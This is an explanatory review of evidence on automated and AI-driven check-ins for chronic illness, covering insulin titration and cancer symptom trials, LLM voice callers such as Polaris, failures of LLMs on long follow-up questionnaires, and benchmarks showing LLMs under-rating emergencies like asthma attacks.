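The trial compared the app with usual care in 32 participants, 16 in each group, over eight weeks. App users took a median of 15 days to reach the right dose, while fewer than half of the usual-care group reached it within the eight weeks. The researchers considered the dose right when a patient's average fasting blood sugar over three days reached the target. By the end, 13 of the 16 app users had their blood sugar under control, compared with 4 of the 16 patients in usual care.

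The groups had the same average number of visits to a diabetes clinician (1.3), so extra appointments don't explain the result. The most likely explanation is that doses changed much more often with the app, 7.3 times per patient compared with 1.6 without it. Daily reminders to log readings didn't help much without frequent dose changes. The usual-care patients also had a smart speaker, which reminded them every day to record their blood sugar and insulin online, but their average fasting blood sugar rose by 23 mg/dL, while it fell by 46 mg/dL in the app group.

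Nayak and colleagues also report that app users took 83% of their insulin doses, compared with 50% in usual care. The true gap may be smaller, because the figures come from patients' own logs, and a dose that someone took but forgot to record could look like a missed one.

Such a large difference in such a small trial is encouraging, but these patients may not be typical. The researchers screened 330 people to find the 32, all of whom spoke English and could use the technology at home. Eight weeks is also short for a lifelong illness. Patients had 11 mild episodes of low blood sugar with the app and 10 without it, and no severe ones. But only 16 people used the app, so a safety problem that affects one patient in six could, by chance, not have appeared.

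Usual care in this trial was also a weak comparison, because patients had so few dose changes. The app might show a smaller benefit when compared with weekly phone calls from a nurse. *An Innovative Insulin Dose Self-Titration Toolkit* notes earlier studies in which patients who adjusted their own insulin did as well as or better than those whose doctors adjusted it. But those programmes needed close medical supervision, which is hard to provide for everyone. The app may mainly help by doing some of that supervision cheaply.

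More personalised advice doesn't always improve blood sugar control. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review from October 2026, describes a trial of software that learned from each patient's history to recommend mealtime insulin doses in type 1 diabetes. Among the 33 people analysed, it did no better than an ordinary dose calculator. Patients accepted 79% of its recommendations and 94% of the calculator's, so distrust may have limited any benefit.

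### Weekly questionnaires in cancer care

The best evidence on symptoms comes from people with cancer. An early trial at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York enrolled 766 patients having chemotherapy for advanced tumours. Researchers randomly assigned them to usual care or to weekly emails that asked them to report 12 common side effects on a website. A nurse received an alert when a patient reported a severe side effect or a marked change.

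According to *Remote Oncology Care*, quality of life improved for 34% of the monitored patients and 18% of the others. Among the monitored patients, 34% went to an emergency department, compared with 41% of the others. Median survival was 31.2 months with the weekly questionnaires and 26.0 months without them (p = 0.04). Five extra months would be a larger gain than many new cancer drugs achieve, but the result came from a single specialist centre and was only just statistically significant.

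A much broader trial, PRO-TECT, then tested the idea at 52 community cancer practices across the United States. The researchers assigned whole practices to weekly questionnaires or usual care and enrolled 1,191 adults with metastatic cancer, meaning cancer that has spread. Patients answered the questionnaires online or through an automated phone line for up to a year, and severe or worsening symptoms triggered an alert to the care team.

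The questionnaires had a small effect on how patients felt. After three months, monitored patients did about 2.5 points better on 0-to-100 scales of physical function, symptoms and quality of life, according to *Electronic Symptom Monitoring with PROs Improves Patient-Reported Physical Function* (2022), a summary from the European Society for Medical Oncology. For physical function, researchers put the smallest difference that matters to patients at 2 to 7 points, so this average difference is near the bottom of the range. But the share of patients whose physical function improved by at least 5 points was 7.7 percentage points higher with the questionnaires, or about one extra patient in 13.

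The survival benefit did not reappear. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Home-based monitoring improves quality of life* (2025), which covers the final results, reports similar survival in both groups. Monitored patients had 6.1% fewer emergency visits and went 16% longer before their first one. (The university doesn't give the underlying rates, so it isn't clear whether 6.1% is a relative reduction or a difference in percentage points.)

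The earlier survival result may have been due to chance, or the first trial may have benefited from unusually good follow-up at a leading cancer hospital. PRO-TECT also overlapped with the pandemic, when nurses probably had less time to respond to alerts. Whatever the reason, PRO-TECT, the larger trial, is the better guide to what an ordinary cancer clinic could expect.

Patients in PRO-TECT knew which group they were in, and the comparison group got no equivalent extra attention. ESMO notes that either could explain some of the improvement in patients' questionnaire answers. The drop in emergency visits is harder to explain that way, because it doesn't depend on those answers.

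The German PRO B trial found a larger effect on fatigue but has more serious weaknesses. In *Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Monitoring With Alert-Based Interventions in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, Karsten, Gebert and colleagues (2026) analysed 909 women at 52 centres. The monitored group answered 51 to 57 questions a week in a phone app. If a woman's answers got worse, the app emailed her centre, whose staff had to phone her within 48 hours. The comparison group filled in the same kind of questionnaire every three months, but their clinicians never saw the answers.

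After six months, fatigue was 5.4 points lower in the monitored group, on a scale where the general population's standard deviation is 10 points. The researchers considered a difference of 3.3 points enough to matter. Physical function also improved by a worthwhile amount, but overall quality of life differed by only 0.8 points, less than the 2.9 they considered important.

The women answered their first questionnaire after the researchers had assigned them to groups, and the monitored women already reported 2.6 points less fatigue than the comparison group. Karsten and colleagues adjusted for this gap. But if some women had guessed their group and answered more hopefully, the guess could have affected their later answers too, and no adjustment would fix that. The comparison group also returned fewer questionnaires at six months (74% against 89%).

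PRO B also found weak evidence of fewer hospital stays and longer survival. Insurance records covered only 235 of the women, and among them the monitored group had about half the rate of hospital stays (an estimated ratio of 0.52). The published confidence interval, 0.45 to 0.78, isn't centred on that estimate, so one of the numbers may be a misprint. After a year, 87.6% of monitored women and 84.7% of the others were alive. But the researchers lost track of 26.7% of the comparison group and 14.3% of the monitored group, which is too uneven for the survival result to outweigh PRO-TECT.

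The app sent 3,019 alerts, and staff contacted the patient after 2,559 of them. Nearly half of those contacts required no action, and staff resolved another 44% over the phone. That workload seems manageable for a cancer centre, but *Providers’ perspectives on implementing alert-based patient-reported outcome monitoring* mentions that centres received an allowance for every patient they enrolled. Staff at a clinic without that money might not follow up as reliably.

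### Beyond cancer

These results may not carry over well to other long-term illnesses. People on cancer treatment often have new and unpleasant symptoms, many of which a nurse can ease within days by changing a medicine. They also have a specialist team that knows them. Someone with well-controlled diabetes may have no symptoms to report, and high blood pressure usually causes none. Ethan Basch, who led PRO-TECT, says the evidence is less conclusive for people whose cancer hasn't spread.

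Kidney failure is a more promising comparison, because people on haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, often have fatigue, pain, itching and cramps, and they see clinical staff regularly. *The Symptom Monitoring with Feedback Trial (SWIFT)* describes a trial in Australia and New Zealand that aims to recruit up to 2,400 patients. Patients report their symptoms on a tablet every three months, and their clinicians see the results. A similar French trial with 2,293 patients began in February 2026, according to Tundra Space's *Impact on Quality of Life of Symptoms Routine E-monitoring Among Dialysis Patients*. The main outcome of both trials is quality of life, so they should give a much better idea of whether the cancer results apply elsewhere. But PRO-TECT used weekly questionnaires, so a disappointing result from questionnaires every three months wouldn't rule out a benefit from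 asking more often.

In a randomised study of heart failure reported by HCPLive, clinicians who saw patients' answers to a standard questionnaire judged those patients' health more accurately, and the patients were more likely to feel that their clinician understood their symptoms. Patients may value being understood for its own sake, but it won't necessarily make them less breathless, because a doctor who understands a symptom better may still have nothing new to offer for it.

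### Deciding who needs a therapist

Check-ins can also help a clinic decide which patients need more staff time. John Piette of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested this in 278 American veterans with chronic back pain. They offered everyone ten weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that teaches people to cope with pain and stay active. Neuroscience News published the trial's abstract and a statement from the university.

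In the standard group, a therapist phoned each patient for 45 minutes every week. In the other group, patients answered a short automated call every day about how they were doing. Software used their answers to recommend one of three options for the following week: a 45-minute call with a therapist, a 15-minute call, or a recorded message from the therapist. It used reinforcement learning, a kind of AI that tries different options and gradually favours those that lead to better results. The automated calls were scripted, so the AI recommended the next week's support but didn't converse with patients.

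The trial was a noninferiority trial, designed to test whether the AI-supported programme was meaningfully worse than the standard one, and it found that it was not. On a disability scale from 0 to 24, patients in the AI-supported group scored 0.7 points better after three months and 1.2 points better after six, although both differences could be due to chance. At six months, 37% of them had a clinically meaningful improvement in disability, compared with 19% of the standard group. The AI-supported programme used less than half as much therapist time.

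More patients also finished the AI-supported programme (82% against 57%), which could explain some of the difference at six months. But finishing it was easier, since in some weeks patients only had to listen to a recording. About nine in ten participants were men and the average age was 64, so the programme might work differently for other people with back pain.

Both groups got therapy, so the trial doesn't show that daily calls relieve pain on their own. It also doesn't show how much the learning software contributed. A simple rule, such as giving a long call to anyone whose pain had got worse, might have saved as much time. To find out, researchers would have to compare the software with such a rule while giving both groups the same daily calls.

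### Better data and better health

In the more successful programmes, patients' answers regularly changed their care. The insulin app changed the dose, the cancer nurses phoned, and Piette's software changed the length of the next therapy session. Having a nurse who could act wasn't enough for BP Pal, whose patients got about 0.2 more treatment changes than patients in usual care over six months, while the insulin app's patients got nearly six more in two months. Many BP Pal patients also had much lower blood pressure at home than at the clinic, so there was less to treat than the researchers had expected.

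The number of readings is a poor measure of success. When Advocate Health's AI callers phoned 15,000 people with high blood pressure, the health system counted readings and offers of follow-up, but those figures don't show whether anyone's blood pressure fell. A useful early measure would be how many patients had their treatment changed because of a reading, and a later one would be whether the change worked.

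Reviews of conversational systems are more optimistic but inconclusive. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, reviewed 54 randomised trials of medical AI and found the most consistent benefits among the 22 trials of systems that talk to people or adapt to them, particularly for managing chronic illness and taking medicines. However, they classified each trial as positive, neutral, mixed or negative without pooling effect sizes, so a tiny benefit could count the same as a large one. In 12 of the 54 trials, the comparison group got nothing or went on a waiting list, which makes it easier for any programme to appear effective.

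Peerbolte, van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents Supporting Self-Management in People With a Chronic Disease*, looked more closely at 25 studies published up to April 2024. Most were early tests, and more systems used fixed rules than AI. Fifteen of the 23 systems were combined with something else, such as a measuring device, extra information or weekly calls from study staff, so the conversation may have contributed little to any improvement in those patients.

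## What does an AI caller add to a fixed script?

An AI caller would most clearly help when a heart failure patient texts "my legs are swollen" to the Pennsylvania programme and gets an error message back. It could accept the same sentence as an answer and ask when the swelling began. Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar (2025) expect callers built on LLMs to extend care to patients there aren't enough staff to phone (*How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine*).

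Letting people answer in their own words also creates a new kind of error. Unlike a keypress, a reply such as "not too bad, considering" has to be interpreted, and the software may get it wrong. There is decent evidence that AI callers can hold such conversations, but very little that the calls improve patients' health.

### From speech to summary

*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of an LLM call. It describes Polaris, the system behind the calls that Hippocratic AI sells. The company produced both the account and all the figures in it.

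The software first has to separate the patient's voice from a television or a spouse in the background, then turn it into text. Many check-in questions have yes-or-no answers, and very short answers are hard to transcribe. "No" sounds like "now", "five" sounds like "fine", and a one-word answer has no surrounding sentence to check it against. When a transcript contains only one word, Polaris lists words that sound similar, and a second model chooses the one that best fits the conversation. This takes an extra tenth of a second and, according to the company, cut errors on single words from 2.4% to 0.2%.

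Polaris also checks for answers that don't make sense. If a patient seems to report an impossible dose, it asks specifically about the dose instead of asking them to repeat everything. Mistakes are harder to catch when the wrong answer is plausible, such as when a patient reads out a systolic pressure of 150 and the software transcribes it as 115.

The main LLM then composes a reply, which it has to begin within about half a second. People usually leave only about a fifth of a second between turns in a conversation, and a pause of more than a second starts to feel awkward. Recognising speech and generating a voice use up part of that second. Most of the models that scored highest on the company's chosen test of supportive conversation are too slow, typically taking between 2 and 22 seconds to start answering. The model on the phone is therefore not the best one available, so checking its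 output is more important.

Polaris uses more than thirty supervisor models for checks, each with a narrow task such as detecting an overdose, assessing a lab result or determining whether a human should take over. Some guide the main model during the conversation, and others can make it pause before a sensitive step. The company compared error rates with and without the supervisor models, and included GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, as a baseline.

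| Task | GPT-4o | Main model alone | With supervisor models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab results and vital signs | 18.0% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| Medicines | 10.9% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Passing the patient to a human | 15.0% | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| Booking appointments | 23.1% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Filling in forms | 64.6% | 15.0% | 0.5% |

If these figures are right, the checking matters a great deal, because the main model alone got about one in 14 decisions about human help wrong. But the 0.01% figure is hard to reconcile with the company's 0.5% error rate in transcribing medicines and numbers. Either the follow-up questions catch about 49 of every 50 such mistakes, or the reviewers compared each answer with a transcript that already contained the mistake.

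The last stage is the paperwork and the hand-off. Polaris can book an appointment, send a text or transfer the call, and a separate check of the clinic's schedule confirms that a booking exists. After the call, another model compares the completed form with the whole conversation. This stage deserves as much attention as the conversation itself, because a nurse who reads only the summary won't know about a symptom it omits.

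### Who chooses the next question

An older decision-tree caller can handle "my legs are swollen" if its designers planned for swelling, but it can't follow up on anything they didn't anticipate. Its advantage is that a clinic can read the whole script before the first call and know what patients will hear.

An LLM caller writes its questions during the call, so it can follow up on an unexpected answer. But it may word the same question differently each week. The single word "usual" caused problems in the COPD questionnaire in Hull, so a change of wording could easily be mistaken for a change in the patient.

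Some developers want to keep the LLM out of clinical decisions. Hodson (2026) reports on Atman Health, an American company that is building a federally funded system for heart failure. Its LLM reads records and talks to patients by phone and chat. A separate rules engine, software that applies explicit if-then rules, makes every clinical decision. The company says the engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria, 6,900 schedules for changing doses and over 100 sequences for sorting symptoms by urgency. The same facts always produce the same recommendation, and the engine records the reasoning behind it so that a cardiologist can inspect it.

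Atman Health's design is attractive and resembles the one in the insulin trial by Nayak and colleagues, where AI handled the speech and fixed rules set the dose. That trial had one of the more impressive results of any conversational system. Atman Health has announced plans but has no trial results yet.

A rules engine also can't correct what the LLM passes to it. If a patient says "my shoes feel tight" and the LLM records no swelling, the engine will correctly apply 9,000 criteria to the wrong facts. Mukherjee and colleagues similarly argue that many apparent reasoning errors start as hearing errors.

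Kim and colleagues suggest that a system like Sentinel, which sorts home readings by urgency, could pass worrying ones to a voice agent that calls the patient. They add that the combination would need separate validation.

### LLMs and long questionnaires

An LLM that chats fluently may still be bad at getting through a form. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this in December 2025 in *Evaluating the Challenges of LLMs in Real-world Medical Follow-up*. They collected 32 follow-up forms from real medical projects, ranging from 10 to 146 questions. More than half had branches, where one answer determines the next question.

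The researchers chose three forms, with 10, 45 and 53 questions, and told three LLMs to work through each one. The longest form also had branches and blanks to fill in. Qwen-plus, one of the three LLMs, also played the three patients: one concise, one long-winded, and one vague and prone to digress. Each patient went through each form with each model ten times, which should make 30 conversations per model and form.

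All three models handled the 10-question form well. On the 53-question form, the researchers counted these errors:

| Error | Qwen-plus | DeepSeek-chat | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended the conversation early | 20 | 3 | 5 |
| Skipped or missed questions | 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Took the wrong branch | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Repeated questions | 11 | 23 | 15 |
| Changed the question | 12 | 13 | 18 |

Ending early and skipping questions are the dangerous errors, because the missing question may be the one about chest pain. Repetition is mostly annoying, but it can make conversations far too long. GPT-4.1 never finished the 45-question form within the 80-turn limit, and one conversation in the study lasted 3,133 turns.

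Liu and colleagues then built a second system in which ordinary program code, rather than the LLM, chose the next question, followed the branches and went back to anything the patient hadn't answered. The LLM still phrased the questions and interpreted the replies, and it grouped related questions so that the patient could answer several at once. Conversations were on average 47% shorter, and the system still interpreted answers accurately on long forms, where the LLM alone had become less accurate.

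The second system had an advantage, though. The researchers gave it sample answers to help it interpret replies, and these came from the same three simulated patients they tested it on. The tests also used typed text and models that are now well behind the best, and real patients are less predictable than simulated ones.

These failures matter most for long questionnaires, such as the 51 to 57 weekly questions in the German breast cancer trial. Michigan's heart failure texts had only six questions, which any of these models could probably manage. Even for a short questionnaire, though, having ordinary code control the order of questions takes little effort and prevents a whole class of mistakes, so there seems to be little reason for a clinic to choose a system without it.

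### CHAT-AF and the company that disappeared

Of the randomised trials, CHAT-AF, from Sydney, comes closest to testing an AI caller. *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues, 2025) studied people with this common irregular heart rhythm who had recently been to hospital. The caller recognised free speech but used a decision tree, not an LLM. It was due to ring each patient seven times over six months to ask about symptoms and medicines and to teach them about their condition. If an answer was worrying, a researcher called the patient within 24 to 48 hours.

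Trivedi and colleagues aimed to recruit 385 patients but recruited only 103, of whom 82 had the calls and 21 had usual care. After six months, quality of life on a 100-point scale was 2.1 points higher with the calls. The confidence interval ran from 7.8 points worse to 12.0 points better. They had planned the trial to detect a difference of 7 points, so the result is compatible with a worthwhile benefit, a similar-sized harm, or no effect.

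They also report that quality of life improved significantly only in the group that got the calls. This is less encouraging than it sounds because the average gains were close, at 7.1 points with the calls and 5.0 without. The group that got the calls had 66 patients at the end and the other had 18, and such a small group would need a much bigger change to reach statistical significance.

The trial stopped early because another organisation bought the company that supplied the calls, and the service ended. By then, only 20 of the 82 patients had received all seven contacts. The researchers sent the others the remaining questions as online surveys and looked for a new supplier, but didn't find one. They also couldn't get a technical description of the software they had been testing. A clinic that hands its check-ins to an outside company runs the same risk, and may get less warning.

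The switch from calls to surveys allowed an unplanned comparison. Patients completed 67% of the calls and 53% of the surveys, and Trivedi and colleagues suggest this may be because the calls felt more like a human conversation. But the surveys came later in the programme, when people were losing interest anyway. Completion fell from 76% at the first contact to 47% at the last. The researchers also counted a contact as complete if the patient answered half of the questions, which is a generous standard for a safety check. They have since registered a larger trial of an improved version.

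### A heart failure assistant that patients never spoke to

ASSIST-HF, a British pilot trial, did use an LLM, and its results look better. The trial enrolled 60 people newly diagnosed with heart failure at one hospital (Navarese, Leader and colleagues, 2026, *Design and Architecture of a Generative-AI-Supported, Nonphysician-Delivered Model for GDMT Optimization*). Half had usual care from doctors and nurses. The other half had a visit or phone call every two weeks for 12 weeks with staff without medical training.

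The staff asked scripted questions and typed the answers into the system, along with blood pressure, weight and recent blood results. The software searched a library of heart failure guidelines for relevant passages and gave them to GPT-4, which recommended starting, raising or delaying each medicine. Its instructions were to hold back any dose increase and recommend medical attention if it detected a warning sign such as fainting, chest pain or high potassium. A cardiologist elsewhere reviewed every recommendation before the patient heard it, and wrote any prescription.

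Patients in the AI group reached better doses of all the main types of medicine. They also had lower levels of NT-proBNP, the blood marker of heart strain, and fewer hospital stays. Navarese and colleagues don't give the number of hospital stays in their account of the design, and with 30 people in each group, a few more or fewer admissions could change that result.

The cardiologist never disagreed with the software over safety. Thirty patients with a visit every two weeks would produce about 180 recommendations, and even if all of them were safe, the true rate of unsafe ones could plausibly be as high as 1 in 60. The cardiologist also saw the software's suggestion before deciding, which makes agreement more likely.

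The bigger difficulty is that the two groups differed in more than their use of AI. Patients in the AI group had a fixed appointment every fortnight, while the timing of appointments in usual care depended on medical need and on which clinics had space. In England in 2024, only 46% of people in hospital with heart failure promptly received all four recommended medicines, so there was plenty of room for improvement. A nurse with a paper protocol and the same fortnightly slots might have done as well. The trial also excluded people with dementia, severe kidney disease or a history of heart failure, who are harder to treat.

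Patients didn't use the tool in the ASSIST-HF trial, but the Christ Hospital's publicity for the trial, *AI Assistant Helps Recently Hospitalized Patients with Heart Failure Diagnosis* (2026), reports that patients can use it instead of calling the on-call doctor. The trial is decent early evidence that an LLM can help a supervised team adjust heart medicines, but it provides no evidence about an LLM that questions patients by itself.

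### Other randomised results

A much larger trial, *Artificial intelligence–enhanced management system for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease* (Ba, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026), assigned 1,100 patients at a Beijing heart hospital to usual care or a phone app for three months. The app collected test results, compared them with guideline targets and told patients when to seek a consultation. Automated voice calls reminded them to keep up.

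At the end of the trial, 45% of the app group and 35% of the others had their blood pressure on target. LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, was 3.2 mg/dL lower with the app, less than half the difference the trial was designed to detect. Heart attacks, strokes, deaths and heart-related hospital stays were about equally common, affecting 14 patients in the app group and 12 in the other.

Despite the title, the app used fixed rules for all its decisions, and the AI calls were only reminders. About half of the 5,498 call attempts got through. More of the app group went to their outpatient appointments (86% versus 73%), which may explain much of the benefit. The trial is therefore good evidence for automated prompting but provides little evidence about conversation.

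An older trial shows that giving a fixed script a voice doesn't guarantee fewer hospital stays or emergency visits. *Voice activated remote monitoring technology for heart failure patients* (Shara, Bjarnadottir and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 people in Washington, DC, who were given a smart speaker that asked daily yes-or-no questions about symptoms, with 30 people in usual care. The 20 people who stayed in the speaker group had three hospital stays for heart failure and one emergency visit, while the usual-care group had none. These counts come from the results table, but the abstract reports two hospital stays.

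The trial doesn't show that the speaker harmed anyone, because the numbers are tiny and leaving out the ten people who withdrew undid the random assignment. Patients who reported more symptoms didn't seem more likely to go to hospital, which is the same weakness that text and keypad questionnaires have.

Researchers have also run randomised trials of LLM chatbots that teach chronically ill people and answer their questions, which is a different task from noticing that a patient is getting worse. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied people with kidney disease in *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, and Huang, Xin and colleagues (2026) studied people with osteoporosis in *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education*.

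### One death against four

The most striking result for an AI caller comes from a pilot without random assignment, *Conversational AI for remote monitoring in heart failure* (2026). Software phoned 86 patients every week for a year to ask about symptoms and vital signs, and nurses reviewed the alerts. Another 40 patients received usual care. The published summary describes the calls as using "natural language processing", which could mean an LLM or a decision tree.

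Patients completed 3,919 of 4,272 scheduled calls over a year, or 91.7%, which is a high rate for that length of time. The calls produced 1,962 alerts, about one for every two completed calls, and nurses took 648 actions in response. Most often they phoned the patient. About 51 of the actions were changes to medicines, or about one for every 77 completed calls.

About a third of the alerts led to action, which is low compared with a recent study in cancer care. *Evaluation of an AI-assisted digital health follow-up system integrating humanistic care* followed people having chemotherapy, and nurses took further action on 168 of 214 alerts. The two systems may have had different thresholds for sending alerts. Side effects of cancer treatment are also easier for a nurse to act on, as they were with scripted check-ins.

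One of the 86 patients who got calls died of heart or circulation problems (1.2%), compared with four of the 40 in usual care (10.0%). The researchers report this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.035). If just one of those four patients had survived, the same kind of test would give a p-value of about 0.09, which would not count as significant.

A broader measure, which combined deaths from any cause with hospital stays for heart failure, was 61% lower in the group that got calls. The confidence interval ran from an 84% reduction to a 4% reduction, so it also came close to including no effect. Patients were not assigned at random, so those who got the calls may have been healthier or more conscientious to begin with. The researchers call the outcomes exploratory and want randomised trials. With both Tele-HF and the Pennsylvania texts, a large randomised trial failed to repeat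 promising earlier results.

### Remembering the last call

A nurse who rings every week gets to know a patient, and developers hope that memory will let an AI caller do something similar. *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management* (Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Hippocratic AI's system remembers patients between calls. After each call, an LLM compares the transcript with its notes on the patient, then updates existing notes, deletes outdated ones and writes new ones. A final check removes sensitive material such as passwords and political opinions. At the next call, the main model receives all the notes and selects which to mention.

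The notes can cover a symptom, a family event or a worry about a medicine. Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of a man who dislikes his blood pressure cuff but hopes to see his daughter married. An early version of the caller reminded him that he needed to survive until the wedding. The company retrained it to be gentler.

Sanz Ausin and colleagues analysed 4,415 calls with 4,189 people, who were 72 on average and mostly had conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and heart disease. Only 49% of the calls ran to completion. Patients averaged 1.05 calls each, so nearly everyone was having a first conversation, which is a serious problem for a study of memory.

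The caller used its notes in 250 calls. That seems too many, because 4,415 calls with 4,189 people include only 226 repeat calls, and the researchers point out that the caller has no notes to use on a first call. Perhaps some patients had spoken to the system before the study period began.

Each note the caller used was associated with an extra 2.5 minutes of conversation, which the researchers interpret as greater engagement. Longer calls could just as well give the software more chances to use notes, a possibility they acknowledge. Among completed calls alone, the figure dropped to about half a minute. The researchers argue that the link also held among the 250 calls that used notes, but the confidence interval they report, 3.14 to 5.73 minutes, doesn't contain their estimate of 1.83, so at least one of those numbers is wrong.

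Patients who heard more references to earlier calls didn't rate the service any higher, though few calls had both a rating and a memory. The researchers also couldn't check whether the notes were accurate or useful, which seems more important for safety. A note that someone's ankles always swell in the evening could help the AI caller ask a better question, or lead it to dismiss new swelling.

### Reach, cost and flexible answers

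AI callers can reach many people quickly, as the blood pressure calls by Emory and Advocate Health showed. Neither project was a controlled trial, and the success rates of such projects depend heavily on the denominator. Advocate Health got readings from about a tenth of the people on its list, but the share would be far higher among those who picked up, and higher still among those who stayed on the line.

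It is less clear that people are more willing to talk to an AI caller than to a keypad menu. Completion rates for AI callers were 49% in the memory study, 67% in CHAT-AF and 92% in the heart failure pilot. Rates for scripted calls ranged similarly, from 49% among low-income patients in Los Angeles to 90% in a trial of weekly heart failure calls. Completion seems to depend more on who the patients are and whether anyone follows up than on how well the software converses.

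An AI caller appears to save staff time compared with a nurse who phones everybody, but so does a text message, which costs less to run than an LLM with thirty supervisors. In the heart failure pilot, nurses spent 2.4 minutes per patient per week on alerts. At that rate, 1,000 patients would take 40 hours a week, or roughly one full-time nurse, while phoning them all for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours. An AI caller saves money compared with a scripted check-in only if it produces fewer pointless alerts or prevents more expensive care, and these studies don't show that it does either.

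The main difference between the two kinds of check-in is that an AI caller lets patients answer in their own words. Technical tests are good evidence that current systems understand wordy or indirect replies most of the time, and patients who can't manage a menu should benefit most. But understanding more of what patients say has not been shown to lead to better care. A fair test would use a fixed script and an LLM caller to ask the same questions, have the same nurses handle the alerts from both, and compare how many patients got timely treatment and how many went to hospital.

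## What happens after a worrying answer, and where are urgent cases missed?

Imagine a 74-year-old woman called Doreen who has heart failure and lives alone. At nine o'clock on a Friday night she is too breathless to lie flat, which probably means that fluid is collecting in her lungs. She needs to speak to a clinician tonight. Doreen belongs to an automated check-in programme, but the programme could lose her case at any of six points:

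1. It doesn't ask how she is.
2. The software rejects or mishears her reply.
3. She plays down the symptom.
4. The system rates the problem as less urgent than it is.
5. The alert goes to an inbox that nobody is reading.
6. A nurse rings and she doesn't pick up.

### Getting the symptom on record

If Doreen's programme texts her on Tuesdays, as the Pennsylvania blood pressure trial did with its patients, she will go days without a check-in. Even a frequent questionnaire misses people who never answer it. Covidom, a French programme, monitored people with mild COVID-19 at home. According to *Effectiveness and Medicoeconomic Evaluation of Home Monitoring of Patients With Mild COVID-19*, 8,930 of its 60,073 patients (14.9%) never completed a questionnaire, so they could not trigger an alert however ill they became.

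An AI caller can reach a patient and still not ask enough. If a patient says only that she is "a bit puffed", for example, a useful reply would ask whether she can lie flat. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 LLMs what a patient had disclosed so far and classified each reply by what it told the patient to do next: give more information, look after themselves, book an ordinary appointment or get urgent care. The models had been instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of replies did so. The models often recommended care before they knew enough to choose the right kind. The figure may slightly understate how often they asked, because each reply was counted as only one action and some replies mix advice with questions.

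The system then has to understand her reply. The Pennsylvania texting script would reject "can't lie down, no breath". An AI caller wouldn't, but it may cut her off. Adams and colleagues describe current methods of detecting when a patient has finished speaking as fragile, which leads to interruptions and misunderstandings. This matters more for someone who has to stop for breath. If the software takes a pause for the end of her turn, it could register "I'm all right" and miss "as long as I sit up".

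Doreen may also play it down. *BayesBench* (2026) tested LLMs on simulated patients who reported symptoms in four different ways, including playing them down. The models did not reliably use what they had inferred about a patient's style to correct their urgency ratings. The two largest models in one part of the test were Qwen-32B and LLaMA-70B, so stronger commercial models might do better.

### ChatGPT Health and four emergencies

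If Doreen's answer reaches the system intact, the system has to decide how urgent it is. The best-known test of an LLM on this task is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). It tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to give health guidance to the public. The researchers wrote 60 short cases and presented each in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four answers: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

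ChatGPT Health recommended care within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%). The 64 responses covered only four cases: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that can develop when the body lacks insulin), each with and without test results. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test on stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reaction and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health didn't underestimate the urgency in any of its 128 responses.

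So it recognised textbook emergencies but did badly when the danger was that the illness would get worse. In the asthma case it noted that carbon dioxide was rising, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted this partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Doreen's problem is more like the asthma case than a stroke, because she can still talk and may get worse over several hours.

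Reassurance from other people had a smaller effect. In borderline cases, adding a comment from family or friends changed the rating in 13.3% of responses, compared with 3.3% without one. About half of all the changes were towards less urgent care, and nearly all the ratings changed by such a comment stayed within the range doctors considered acceptable. If Doreen mentions that her daughter blames the heat, that could change the rating in a borderline case, but it probably wouldn't get an obvious emergency rated as routine.

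In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same 60 cases through six general-purpose models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region. They tried the original wording and a version written as a patient might put it, and asked for either a letter or an answer in the model's own words. The table gives the number of runs, out of 12, in which the model sent the patient to the emergency department.

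| Case | Original wording, letter | Patient's wording, own words | Patient's wording, letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Share rated too low | 17% | 50% | 21% |

Some cells have two numbers because two LLMs judged the free answers and sometimes disagreed.

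Every answer in the middle column that counted as too low was classed as "24 to 48 hours", but the advice itself was more urgent. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models' advice was to check blood sugar and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scale had no category for a plan like this. A doctor who reviewed two of these answers considered both appropriate and safe.

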